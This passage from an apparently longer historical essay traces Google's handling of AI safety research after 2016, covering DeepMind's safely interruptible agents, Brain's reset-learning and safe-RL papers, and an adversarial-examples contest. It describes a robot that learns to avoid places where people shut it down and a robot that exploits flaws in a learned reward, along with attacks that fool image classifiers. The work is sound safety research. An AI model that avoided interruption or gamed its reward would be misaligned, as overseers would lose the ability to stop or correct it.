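The kill switch Gizmodo referred to was mathematical work from DeepMind, published two weeks earlier. On 8 June, Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) announced the work, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted people to be able to interrupt a learning agent many times without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

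Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, explain the problem with a warehouse robot. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the outdoor job matters more. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the job, going outside is worth only

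½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5,

leaving aside any later rewards. Sorting pays better, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody intended that, and the robot has no wish to escape control. It has just learned from what happened to it.

Their solution starts by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as an event in its surroundings. Whether the robot then wrongly learns to stay inside depends on how it updates its estimates. With a method called Sarsa, the robot judges a move by the action it actually takes next, including a forced shutdown, so it values going out at 0.5 and stays inside. With Q-learning, another common method, it uses the best action available next, whatever really follows. The best action outside is to carry a box, so going out keeps its value of 1 however often it rains.

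Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under fairly standard conditions, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The robot still has to explore enough to learn the job, so the chance that an interruption takes effect must start below 100% and rise towards it over time.

The proof also assumes that the designers wrote the correct reward. Two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cover cases where the designers wrote the wrong one, so the two papers fit together quite well. OpenAI mentioned the DeepMind work in its announcement as a sign of growing interest in safety.

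Orseau and Armstrong were more direct about superintelligence. They cite Bostrom on the fear that a superintelligent agent might resist being shut down. As a counterexample, they describe an ideal agent that is too powerful for any real computer to run but that people could still interrupt safely. Their abstract mentions a "big red button", which probably helped produce the headlines about kill switches. But the Oxford announcement, like Olah's post, doesn't mention superintelligence, although both papers do.

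### Eric Schmidt's change of tone

Schmidt had been dismissing fears about AI all spring. Roberts (2016), in *Google’s Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*, reported that he argued at Columbia University on 28 March that computers running amok were movie fiction, though he said Google's leaders worried about AI in the hands of dictators. He was calm partly because AI could solve problems only after people had done the hard work of defining them. Amodei and his co-authors drew nearly the opposite lesson from this, because negative side effects and reward hacking both begin when people define a problem badly.

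In June, Eric Schmidt was asked in Stockholm about warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. According to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking*, he answered that both were brilliant but neither was a computer scientist. If a bug made computers want to destroy people, he said, people would notice and start turning them off, and the machines would have to move from one computer to the next, a scenario he dismissed by saying "It's a movie."

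Schmidt was right that no AI system in 2016 could have moved from computer to computer. But he assumed that an off switch would keep working, and another part of his company had just published a paper on why that needs some care. The warehouse robot is a small counterexample to his assumption. It learns to avoid the place where people switch it off, even though it is neither hostile nor faulty.

On 28 June, a week after the safety paper came out, Schmidt took a different tone in *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidt and Thrun, 2016). His co-author, Sebastian Thrun, had led Google's self-driving car project and now chaired Udacity, an online education company. The article called the doomsday scenarios "worth thoughtful consideration" and said that the right course was to get to work. MIRI's newsletter reported that Schmidt now publicly supported safety research.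 The Robot Report covered the article alongside Google's list of problems.

Schmidt and Thrun wrote that Google was doing "rigorous research on AI safety", but they did not mention "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" or any of its five problems. Their two examples were letting people interrupt an AI system, which was DeepMind's work, and protecting such systems from cyberattacks, which falls outside the paper's definition of an accident. They ended by saying that their excitement far outweighed the "hypothetical, long-term concerns".

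Their main argument for optimism also conflicted with the paper. They wrote that when one self-driving car makes an error, all the others learn from it, so the cars improve faster than human drivers can. This is a real advantage, but the first error can still hurt someone. The paper covers safe exploration because some errors are too harmful to be used for learning.

### Amodei at Carnegie Mellon

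The day before that article appeared, Amodei presented the paper at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The recording fits the university's programme for 27 June, not the White House workshop on AI safety that the university co-hosted on 28 June. Amodei refers to an introduction by "Bill" and to points that "Eric" had made earlier, and the programme for the 27th lists Bill Scherlis and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft among the opening speakers. Amodei isn't on the programme for the 28th, where the only Google speaker is Sarah Loos.

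The first day was a separate technical meeting that Carnegie Mellon University held to prepare for the public one, according to its event page, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Amodei was therefore talking to specialists, which may be why he was more open than Google was on its blog.

He told them that he and his co-authors had become interested in safety through working with neural networks, which were powerful but opaque and could behave very unpredictably. He thought public discussion had focused "somewhat unhelpfully" on extreme scenarios. He also said that his three categories left out ordinary faults in the software around a machine learning system, such as bugs and security holes, which he considered very important but a separate subject.

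Amodei used Super Mario as an example of a complicated system that breaks under pressure. Someone had shown that a player could make the game run any program by pressing the controller's buttons in the right order. He didn't think a learning agent had ever done this, but the game made it possible, and an agent that tries everything to raise its score might come across something similar.

The earlier speakers had all said a little about long-term worries, so he ended with his own view of them. He called concerns about superintelligence "extreme versions of accident risk" and gave Bostrom's paper-clip machine as a fanciful example. He thought it was too early to work on these concerns directly, because nobody knew what superintelligent systems would look like. He believed the correct response to fears about the far future was a general and principled approach to the safety of current systems.

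Olah's post leaves out this link, which makes the five problems more important by treating them as the first stage of something larger. Amodei was still at Google, so the company evidently did not stop its researchers from making the connection in public.

### What Google said up to 2018

Brain took questions from the public on Reddit on 11 August 2016. The team's introduction, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *The Google Brain Team To Answer Questions On Machine Learning Tomorrow* (2016), gave its mission as making intelligent machines and using them to improve people's lives. Information Age reported that Jeff Dean said in the session that he was concerned about AI safety and policy, and that he also raised the lack of diversity among AI researchers. He presented safety as one of several issues for the field, not as Brain's speciality.

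Dean took much the same approach in his review of 2016, published the following January. He discussed the paper briefly under a heading that covered both safety and fairness, and described it as an outline of problems where real research remained to be done. The progress on safety he then reported was on the privacy of training data, which was not one of the paper's five problems. In his review of 2017, he wrote a good deal about privacy, security and adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. Brain had come to use the term "safety" loosely, and most of the work it reported under that label was work the team would have recognised as machine learning anyway.

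Not all of Google's executives had changed their tone. In September 2017 John Giannandrea, who ran both search and AI at the company, told a conference in San Francisco that he was "definitely not worried about the AI apocalypse". Fortune (2017) also quotes him as calling the leap from current systems to superhuman intelligence "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible". Taken literally, this doesn't contradict the paper, whose authors had also avoided that leap. But Amodei had said it was too early to work on superintelligence directly, which is much milder than calling it irresponsible to raise the subject.

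The most formal statement came in June 2018, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI Principles. Thousands of employees had protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and much of the attention went to a promise not to build AI for weapons. The third of the seven objectives said that Google's AI should "be built and tested for safety", and committed Google to using strong safety practices "to avoid unintended results that create risks of harm".

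That is close to the paper's definition of an accident, a word Olah's post had avoided two years earlier. Google also promised that its systems would be "appropriately cautious" and would follow the best practices of safety research. In "appropriate cases", it would test AI in constrained environments and monitor it after release. Constrained testing resembles the paper's advice on safe exploration, though engineers in many fields do the same and Pichai did not cite the paper. The word "appropriate" weakens the promise, because Google would decide which cases qualified and the clause provided for no outside check.

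### Reputation or candour

Google got some credit for responsibility while conceding very little, and there is a decent case that it was managing its reputation. The post that introduced the paper opened with the benefits of AI, described the dangers as minor and left out the one recent failure in a Google product that would have illustrated them. A week later, the company's most senior spokesman cited safety research as a reason for people to stop worrying, but did not describe the paper his own researchers had just published.

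The post looks more innocent alongside what Olah and Amodei were saying elsewhere. Its title includes the word "precision", which Amodei also used at Carnegie Mellon to describe the paper's purpose, so the framing probably came from the researchers. They had their own reason to keep superintelligence in the background, because they were trying to win over colleagues who disliked the subject. Olah also linked to the full paper, so any reader could find the harsher passages, as Engadget's writer did within two days.

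The post described the research fairly but gave a weak account of the harm it was supposed to prevent. "Minor issues today" is the hardest phrase to defend. No draft with comments from Google's press office is public, so it is unclear whether someone there asked for the phrase. Olah may simply have been trying not to sound alarmist.

Schmidt's statements fit the research much less well. He first called the danger a movie plot and later praised work on it, but both times his message was that the public could relax. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was also optimistic, but its optimism depended on people doing the research. Olah had written that Google was "eager to continue" its collaborations on these problems, and outsiders could check that claim against what Brain published next.

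## Follow-up at Google Brain: agents that learn to reset their surroundings

Brain's researchers published dozens of papers a year. Some that came after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dealt with very similar problems but were not necessarily inspired by it. A later paper can reasonably count as a follow-up if it cites "Concrete Problems", shares an author with it, or describes its purpose in the same terms, such as preventing accidents or negative side effects.

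A shared subject alone is weak evidence that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" influenced a later paper. Engineers already had good reasons to stop expensive robots from breaking themselves, and researchers had worked on safe exploration for years before 2016. A citation or a shared author doesn't prove much influence either, because researchers often cite a well-known paper in passing, and an author may move on to something different.

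*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), a Brain project, looks like an obvious follow-up. It describes agents trained to undo what they had just done and to stop before doing anything they couldn't undo, which seems to address both safe exploration and negative side effects. Benjamin Eysenbach was in Brain's residency programme, and one of his three co-authors, Sergey Levine, also worked at Berkeley. The team presented the work in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

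### Why robots wait for people

A reinforcement learning agent needs many attempts at a task, and most methods assume that every attempt begins from the same starting point. Going back to the start takes no effort in a simulator, but with a real robot, someone usually has to put everything back. Eysenbach and colleagues argued that the main bottleneck in many real tasks was that data collection stopped completely while the robot waited for a person, not that it was slow.

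Some failures can't be fixed just by tidying up. A robot that is learning to clean glasses might break them, and a self-driving car might crash at high speed. Even a simple safety rule needs exceptions. For example, a robot should avoid hitting itself, except when it is clapping. Eysenbach and colleagues described their method as a way for the robot to learn such rules by itself.

### How the method works

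A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Eysenbach's agent learns two of them together. The forward policy does the task and earns the usual reward, while the reset policy earns its reward for returning to the starting state. A walking robot's reset policy, for instance, earns more when the robot is standing upright. Training goes round in a loop:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
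2. The program estimates how well the reset policy could restore the start after that action.
3. If the estimate is high enough, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the program cancels it and the reset policy takes over, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort.
4. At the end of the attempt, the reset policy tries to restore the start, and a new attempt begins.
5. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, a person has to step in.

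The estimate in step 2 is a Q-value, meaning the total reward that a policy can expect after taking a particular action in a particular state. The robot may take action *a* in state *s* only if

*Q*reset(*s*, *a*) > *Q*min,

where *Q*min is a threshold that the designers choose. If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the Q-value is simply the probability that the reset will work. As the reset policy improves, more actions clear the threshold, so the robot can explore further from its starting point.

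A single estimate may be badly wrong in a situation the robot has never seen. The program therefore trains several estimators, usually 20, which start from different random settings. If they disagree, the robot is probably in an unfamiliar situation.

Suppose a robot with a threshold of 0.4 and just five estimators is about to push a puck towards the edge of a table. The estimated chances of getting the puck back are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The mean is 0.58, so a rule based on the mean would allow the push. A pessimistic rule, which stops the robot if any estimate is below the threshold, would cancel it because of the 0.2. If the estimates were 0.60, 0.59, 0.58, 0.57 and 0.56, the mean would be the same, but both rules would allow the push. An optimistic rule would stop the robot only if all five estimates were below 0.4. Eysenbach and colleagues used the pessimistic rule in most of their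 experiments.

### What it saved in simulation

All the experiments were simulations. In a small grid with some squares the agent couldn't leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent and barely changed how long the agent took to solve the task. Another grid had two goals with the same reward, but one was a trap, and the reset policy kept the agent away from it.

Eysenbach and colleagues then tried five harder tasks. In two of them, catching a ball in a cup and putting a peg into a hole, the agent can undo anything it does. In the other three, it can knock a puck out of reach or fall off a cliff, and then it stays stuck until it gets a manual reset.

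The ball task shows why a reset policy can help even when nothing can break. Without resets, an agent that caught the ball earned the most reward by keeping it in the cup, so it got no more practice at catching. The agent with a reset policy kept dropping the ball and trying again, and it learned the task without manual resets.

On the puck task, the new method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary training, which restores the scene after every attempt, but it eventually earned the same reward with half as many manual resets. In one of the cliff tasks, a simulated cheetah runs along a 14-metre cliff. There the new method needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and ended with a much higher reward. The agent in ordinary training had wasted much of its time at the bottom of the cliff.

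This saving comes partly from the robot resetting its own surroundings and partly from the early aborts. To separate the two, Eysenbach and colleagues varied the abort threshold. In these tasks the Q-values ran from 0 to 100, and the usual threshold was 10. Raising it to 80 on the puck task cut manual resets by a third, with almost no loss of reward. On the cheetah task, they report that a threshold of 10 prevented 69 per cent of the "early aborts" that ordinary training would have needed. They must mean manual resets, since ordinary training has no early aborts.

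The robot also needs fewer manual resets if it can make more attempts to reset itself before it asks for help. With one attempt, the puck robot needed 64 per cent fewer manual resets than in ordinary training. With four attempts, the number fell by another factor of 2.5, to about 14 for every 100 in ordinary training. The reward also fell, but by less than a quarter. With more attempts, the cheetah needed almost no manual resets, and its reward didn't fall.

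Using several estimators mattered more than the rule for combining them. With only one estimator, the agent failed to learn the puck task and still needed many manual resets. The three rules gave similar results on the larger tasks, but in the small grid, the pessimistic and mean-based rules kept the agent from solving the task when the threshold was too high.

The setup also helped the agent learn the peg task, a benefit unrelated to safety. The reset policy had the hard job of inserting the peg, and the forward policy pulled it out until an early abort. As the reset policy improved, the aborts came when the peg was further from the hole, so its practice gradually became harder. An agent that only practised inserting the peg never improved.

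These are large savings, but Eysenbach and colleagues ran each of the larger experiments only five times and reported the median of the runs that solved the task. In most experiments, all five runs solved it. In the others, leaving out the failed runs makes the method look better than it was.

### Where it stops working

The method can't protect a robot from unfamiliar dangers, because the robot learns to avoid a state only after it has been in that state, or a similar one, and has needed a manual reset. A robot may have to break a few glasses to learn to handle them this way. That is acceptable, but learning to run a power grid by causing failures is not.

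It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Eysenbach and colleagues suggested giving each kind of reset its own weight, but did not test this. They also expected difficulty with real robots, which have to estimate from noisy sensors how far the scene is from its starting state, something a simulator can measure exactly.

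The method doesn't suit every task, because it assumes that the agent can finish the task in at least one way that it can then reverse. A robot can practise stacking blocks because it can unstack them, but it can't undo cracking an egg. If the threshold is strict, the reset policy will stop the robot from cracking the egg, and if it is loose, someone has to bring a new egg after every success.

### How close it comes to the 2016 proposals

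Two of the suggestions for safe exploration in "Concrete Problems" are close to this method. One was to keep an agent in a region where it can reverse its actions, and the other was to limit it to actions that a trusted controller could recover from. The first requires knowing in advance which region is safe, and the second requires a controller that already works. Eysenbach's agent starts with neither and learns to recover while it learns the task. Designers can use it where nobody has built a safe controller, but its protection is weakest early in training, when the agent is most likely to make mistakes.

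The connection with side effects is looser. In the ball task, the reset policy's reward depends on the distance between the present state and the starting state, which the simplest impact penalty in "Concrete Problems" also uses. Unlike that penalty, the method doesn't penalize the forward policy for moving a chair if the reset policy can put it back. But the method shares the penalty's main flaw, because the reset policy would also put back a chair that someone else had moved.

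The reset policy also ignores any damage that its reward doesn't measure. On the puck task, the reward depends on the puck and the robot's arm. If the robot broke a vase on the same table, the program would still count the reset as a success. To account for such damage, the designers would again have to list everything that might break.

*Leave no Trace* is a training method. Restoring the starting state makes much less sense once a robot is at work, because a cleaning robot, for example, would have to put the dirt back.

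### Applying the test

*Leave no Trace* fails every part of the test. The November 2017 version doesn't cite "Concrete Problems", none of its four authors worked on that paper, and its stated purpose is to train robots with less human help. Eysenbach and colleagues do write about safety and unsafe actions, but those terms were in use before 2016. Both papers cite 2012 work by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel, who defined safe exploration in terms of whether an agent can get back to where it was, and this common source is enough to explain the resemblance.

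Levine did know "Concrete Problems". He co-wrote *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, December 2016), which credits Christiano and Amodei's group with having discussed semi-supervised reinforcement learning. His co-author Chelsea Finn is thanked in "Concrete Problems".

In their version of the idea, an agent can observe its reward in a few settings but not in many others, much as a car might train on closed courses before it drives on public roads. The agent first learns in the settings with rewards, then treats its own successful runs as demonstrations and uses them to infer the reward elsewhere. It did better than an agent that learned only in the settings with rewards and one that simply learned to predict the reward. This work grew out of "Concrete Problems", but the researchers gave their affiliations as Berkeley and OpenAI, not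 Brain.

Levine may have drawn on "Concrete Problems" for the reset work without mentioning it. But he had helped credit it a year earlier when it was relevant, so its absence from *Leave no Trace* is stronger evidence that it didn't influence the reset work.

### Brain papers that pass

A reinforcement learning paper from May 2018 does cite "Concrete Problems", though only one of its four authors, Ofir Nachum, was at Brain and the others were at DeepMind. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an agent to keep its total expected harm below a fixed limit, even during training. The difficulty is that the limit covers a whole attempt, while the agent chooses one action at a time. Their solution gives every state an allowance and restricts the agent to behaviour for which

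harm now + expected allowance in the next state ≤ allowance in the present state.

Suppose the agent's allowance is 3 and driving over an obstacle adds 1 to its total. It may drive over the obstacle only if its expected allowance afterwards is 2 or less. If the starting allowance is no higher than the limit and the agent follows this rule in every state, its expected total stays within the limit.

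Chow and colleagues tested this in a grid of 625 squares where the agent had to reach a goal while crossing few obstacles. Once their learning agents had found a safe policy, they stayed within the limit for the rest of training. The usual approach, in which the objective includes a penalty for harm, was more likely to break the limit. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the agent starts with a safe policy, but their learning agents started with a random one.

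"Concrete Problems" seems to have had little influence on the work of Chow and colleagues. They cite it once, in a sentence on why agents should be safe in use, and say that a set of DeepMind test environments motivated their experiments.

*Adversarial Patch* (2017) is connected to "Concrete Problems" only through Mané, who co-wrote both. He, Brown and three colleagues at Google printed a sticker that makes image classifiers ignore everything else in view. One classifier identified a banana on a table with 97 per cent confidence, but when the sticker was placed beside the banana, it identified a toaster with 99 per cent confidence. The paper doesn't cite "Concrete Problems", and it deals with deliberate attacks rather than accidents.

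A drawing program from Brain and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is a borderline case. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) recorded the facial expressions of 28 people looking at 334 computer-drawn sketches, and trained the program to produce sketches that would make people smile. Other people who compared sketches from the two versions of the program preferred the new version's 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times.

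Jaques and colleagues wrote that an agent motivated by people's visible satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests, and called this a question of AI safety. They don't cite "Concrete Problems", which had used a happy-looking user as an example of a sign of success that is easy to check but unreliable. One person in their data smiled broadly at a scribble, which supports that warning. By 2018 the phrase "AI safety" was too common to be evidence of influence, so their paper probably doesn't count as a follow-up to "Concrete Problems".

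On this evidence, "Concrete Problems" had little direct effect on Brain's reinforcement learning research. However, the test can't detect influence through conversation, and Amodei and Olah had talked to many of their colleagues.

### Resets in robotics today

Brain returned to the subject a few years later. In the 2021 post *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Ferret, a student researcher on the team, described work on estimating whether an agent can reverse an action.

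Roboticists now cite *Leave no Trace* as early work on "reset-free" learning. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) lists it first in a survey of the field, followed by several later approaches. Some researchers choose tasks that fit together, so that one ends where another starts. Others have used a second robot to reset a humanoid that is learning.

Separate forward and reset policies are still in use, for example in fast driving, where a car has to recover from collisions. *ReBound* (2026) is about how such a car should value a crash. If the program ignores recovery time, it underestimates how bad crashes are, and learning becomes unstable. *ReBound* therefore discounts the value of the car's position after recovery according to how long recovery actually took. If each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before and recovery takes 50 steps, a position worth 10 points after recovery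 is worth about 6 at the moment of the crash.

Other researchers are measuring the drawbacks of learning without resets. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) examines the downsides of the practice itself for a robot, and *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests reset-free learning on tasks that vary in how reversible they are. Both cite *Leave no Trace*.

General-purpose AI models have also begun to replace the reset policy. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an AI agent restores the scene after each attempt by calling a series of ready-made robot skills. For delicate jobs, the agent sets the robot up just before the hardest step, such as inserting a pin or seating a graphics card, so that the robot spends its practice on that step. *Find Something You Can't Do* likewise uses models that understand images and text to run the whole practice loop.

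People are still needed, though. *CRONOS* (2026) found that robots controlled by large pretrained models learned less efficiently when the scene was reset less often. Returning only the robot's arm to its starting position, which needs no human help, recovered part of the loss. It raised one model's success rate by 25 percentage points, but by only 10 when full resets were an eighth as frequent.

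## Follow-up at Google Brain: the contest on unrestricted adversarial examples

Brain's clearest follow-up to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was a contest proposed in September 2018 by five of its researchers and Paul Christiano of OpenAI, a co-author of "Concrete Problems". Some entrants would build image classifiers to tell birds from bicycles, and others would try to fool them with any pictures they liked. Two months earlier, another group at Brain had argued that research on adversarial examples mostly ignored how real attackers behave. Ian Goodfellow worked on both projects.

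### The case against tiny changes

In 2013 researchers reported that they could make a good classifier change its label for a photo by altering the photo too slightly for people to notice. By mid-2018 well over fifty papers had studied defences against such changes, and many described the changes as a security threat. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that these papers rarely described a plausible attacker.

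Most of the papers used similar rules. In one common version, the attacker receives a random photo and may raise or lower the brightness of each pixel by at most a fixed amount, ε. If ε is 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel at 100 can be changed to any value from 84 to 116. The defence's score is the share of altered photos it still labels correctly. The limit is a poor match for what people notice, since moving a whole photo one pixel to the side would usually exceed it, even though people would barely see the change.

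Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, then looked for a real system that each kind might attack.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so little that nobody could tell | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past copyright software |
| Anything that seems normal to people nearby | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face recognition camera and the guards |
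| Anything that carries the attacker's content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The top row most closely matches the usual rules and is the only row without an example. Someone watching a pirated boxing match doesn't mind a strange border around the picture, so the pirate has no reason to hide the change.

They also wanted researchers to specify what the attacker knows about the system and who moves first. A defender who moves second can collect examples of the attack and train on them, while one who moves first must build a system that withstands methods nobody has tried yet. Researchers had often left these details unclear, and some defences that looked successful failed as soon as attackers adapted to them.

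The field's favourite example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that anyone who wanted to cause a crash could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no expertise and works in any light. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down.

An attacker may not need to alter a picture. Suppose an undefended classifier gets 5 per cent of ordinary photos wrong, and a defence against tiny changes raises this to 12.5 per cent. Someone who submits ordinary photos until the system misreads one needs an average of 20 attempts against the undefended classifier but only 8 against the defended one. These figures are invented, but many published defences did increase errors on ordinary photos. Gilmer and colleagues list such defences, including one that Jacob Steinhardt, another author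 of "Concrete Problems", had helped to develop.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, the best then available for a standard set of handwritten digits. Nobody had beaten it under the rules it was built for. When Gilmer's team changed only the background, leaving each digit readable, the system's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also caused a misclassification, typically within six attempts, and required no knowledge of the system.

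Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about ordinary errors. He thought the number of mistakes a system could make mattered less than how easily an attacker could find one and repeat it. A defence that caused more ordinary errors could therefore be worth using if attacks were common enough. For one defence, he calculated that this was true if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. He had helped to introduce the limit on pixel changes as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to harder problems, but by 2018 the best solutions had not done so.

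The criticism is persuasive about security but applies less to accidents, which don't need an attacker. A classifier that gives different labels to two photos that look identical has learned something its designers didn't intend, even if no criminal would exploit it. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that researchers had good scientific reasons to study tiny changes. They mainly wanted researchers to stop presenting such work as security research without describing a threat.

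### How the contest was meant to work

The contest dropped the limit on how much an attacker could change an image. An attacker could photograph a bird, draw one with 3D software or generate one with a neural network, according to Google's announcement, Brown and Olsson's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018). A few months earlier, in May, Song, Shu and colleagues had used the term "unrestricted adversarial examples" in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) for pictures that a program makes from scratch.

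*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) estimated how little the old rules covered by comparing the pictures within ε = 16 of any of 40,152 test photos with all possible pictures of the same size. The paper puts the share at one in 10^4494, but its own formula gives about one in 10^47,354. Both figures exaggerate how little the rules covered, because almost all possible pictures are meaningless static.

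They published the detailed rules as a draft and asked for comments:

1. A defender submits a program that answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Its code must be open to everyone.
2. To qualify, the program has to answer correctly on at least 80 per cent of a private set of ordinary pictures. This prevents it from winning by always abstaining. It must also withstand every attack picture from earlier rounds.
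3. Every few weeks a review board picks the most promising programs and offers a small prize for breaking each one. A team can also put up the money for its own program and get it back if nobody succeeds.
4. Attackers study the program and send in pictures, up to ten a day for each team.
5. At least three people label each picture. If they all agree that it shows a bird and the program answers "bicycle", or the reverse, the program has made a confident mistake and is out.
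6. The first program to survive 90 days wins half of the total prize money. The other half is for attackers.

For a picture to be valid, every labeller had to be certain that it contained a bird or a bicycle but not both, even if one was only a toy or a drawing. This ruled out a bird riding a bicycle. The bird or bicycle had to be real, though a photorealistic computer image was allowed. It had to fill at least half the picture, with no part cut off or hidden.

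Brown and colleagues chose the task because people find it trivial and ordinary classifiers can get a perfect score when nobody is trying to fool them. It was still too hard for hand-written rules. They expected the best entries for an easier task to be programs that barely counted as machine learning.

Suppose a program answers only when its confidence is at least 0.9. On 1,000 private pictures, it labels 850 correctly and abstains on the other 150, so it qualifies. Attackers then send in four pictures:

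| Picture | Labellers | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon with altered pixels | All certain it is a bird | Bird, 0.97 | Correct |
| Parrot turned on its side | All certain it is a bird | Bicycle, 0.60 | Abstains, so no mistake |
| Bird riding a bicycle | Not clear | Bicycle, 0.99 | Discarded |
| Computer image of a red bicycle | All certain it is a bicycle | Bird, 0.95 | Confident mistake |

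The red bicycle eliminates the program from the contest, and would do so even if attackers had already sent 9,999 valid pictures without causing a confident mistake. On an ordinary test, one mistake in 10,000 would be an excellent result.

### The warm-up and the missing prize

Before the main contest, Brown and colleagues held a warm-up with three fixed attacks. The first rotated and shifted pictures. The second estimated which small pixel changes would most reduce the program's confidence in the right answer, and the third altered pixels by following the boundary between the program's two answers. The contest's code page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the results as the percentage of correct answers when a program may abstain on a fifth of the pictures.

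| Program | Date | Ordinary pictures | Rotated and shifted | Pixels, by confidence | Pixels, by boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain baseline, trained on a large general photo collection | September 2018 | 100 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Brain baseline, trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 98.8 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | January 2019 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95 |
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

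Brain's baselines handled ordinary pictures almost perfectly but failed on nearly every picture with altered pixels. Fifteen months later, Qin and Uesato of DeepMind had a perfect score. Uesato had also helped devise one of the pixel attacks.

This was progress on those three attacks, but a perfect score in the warm-up was weak evidence of how a defence would do in the full contest. Brown and colleagues had shown this themselves with a deliberately uninteresting defence. It stopped both pixel attacks, but a person with a camera could probably have beaten it in an afternoon. It added random noise to each picture, which kept moving the boundary that one attack followed, and it rounded its confidence to 0 or 1, which hid the small differences that the other attack relied on.

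After Qin and Uesato's entry, the organisers wrote that they were checking it with their advisory board and "preparing to launch the full-fledged version of the contest". That notice is still on the code page. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to the entry *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* in Good First Issue, a directory of software projects. There is no public record of a launch or a payment, and the rules had left the size of the prize to be decided later. The contest almost certainly ended with the warm-up, so nobody could have won the main prize.

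It is unclear why the contest stalled. One of its leaders, Catherine Olsson, later moved to Open Philanthropy, so it may have lost one of the people who kept it going. The code is now in Open Philanthropy's account. Olsson was still interested in the subject, and Open Philanthropy lists her as an investigator for a $330,000 grant to the Berkeley professor Dawn Song for research on adversarial robustness, meaning how well a system withstands adversarial attacks.

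### The link to "Concrete Problems"

The paper by Gilmer and colleagues doesn't cite "Concrete Problems", shares no author with it, and is about deliberate attacks rather than accidents, so it meets none of the three criteria for influence. Both papers use Goodhart's law, but this is weak evidence of influence because many economists use it too.

Brown and colleagues don't cite "Concrete Problems", but Christiano is an author of both papers, and the papers' stated purposes are partly the same. Brown and colleagues wanted systems that never make confident mistakes, and wrote that this would protect against "unintentional accidents" as well as attackers. One of their examples is a car whose vision system is wrongly sure that nobody is in front of it. Another is a home assistant that sends a private message to the wrong person because it was too confident to ask.

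The influence may have come more through OpenAI than through the authors at Brain. Tom Brown, who led the contest with Olsson, had worked with Christiano and Amodei on their 2017 method for learning from human comparisons. Olsson had also come to Brain from OpenAI. In an interview that November, published as *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), she said there was "really not much happening at Google Brain" if AI safety meant research by people who used that name for it. She thought a good deal of the lab's other work was still relevant, including research on robustness, privacy and fairness.

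The contest is close to the 2016 paper's problem of distributional shift, but with an attacker choosing the new data. Allowing systems to abstain matches the paper's goal of a system that can detect when it is doing badly. But the paper's proposed speech experiment used accents and background noise, which nobody selects to cause errors, so a system could handle those well and still lose the contest.

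"Concrete Problems" had also warned that adversarial examples could fool a learned reward function. Suppose a neural network looks at photos of a room and rewards a cleaning robot when the room seems tidy. As the robot tries thousands of ways to earn more reward, it is in effect searching for photos that the network misjudges, as an attacker would, even though it has no hostile intent. If the network could abstain, a person could check the doubtful cases. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, treats vulnerability to adversarial examples as a serious problem for existing proposals to align AI, because every current machine learning system has it.

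The contest would have tested only part of this. Its judges discarded any picture that people found unclear, so a program could call random static a bicycle with complete confidence and not be penalized. A robot looking for reward has no reason to stick to clear pictures, so a winning program could still have been a poor reward function.

### Too hard or too artificial

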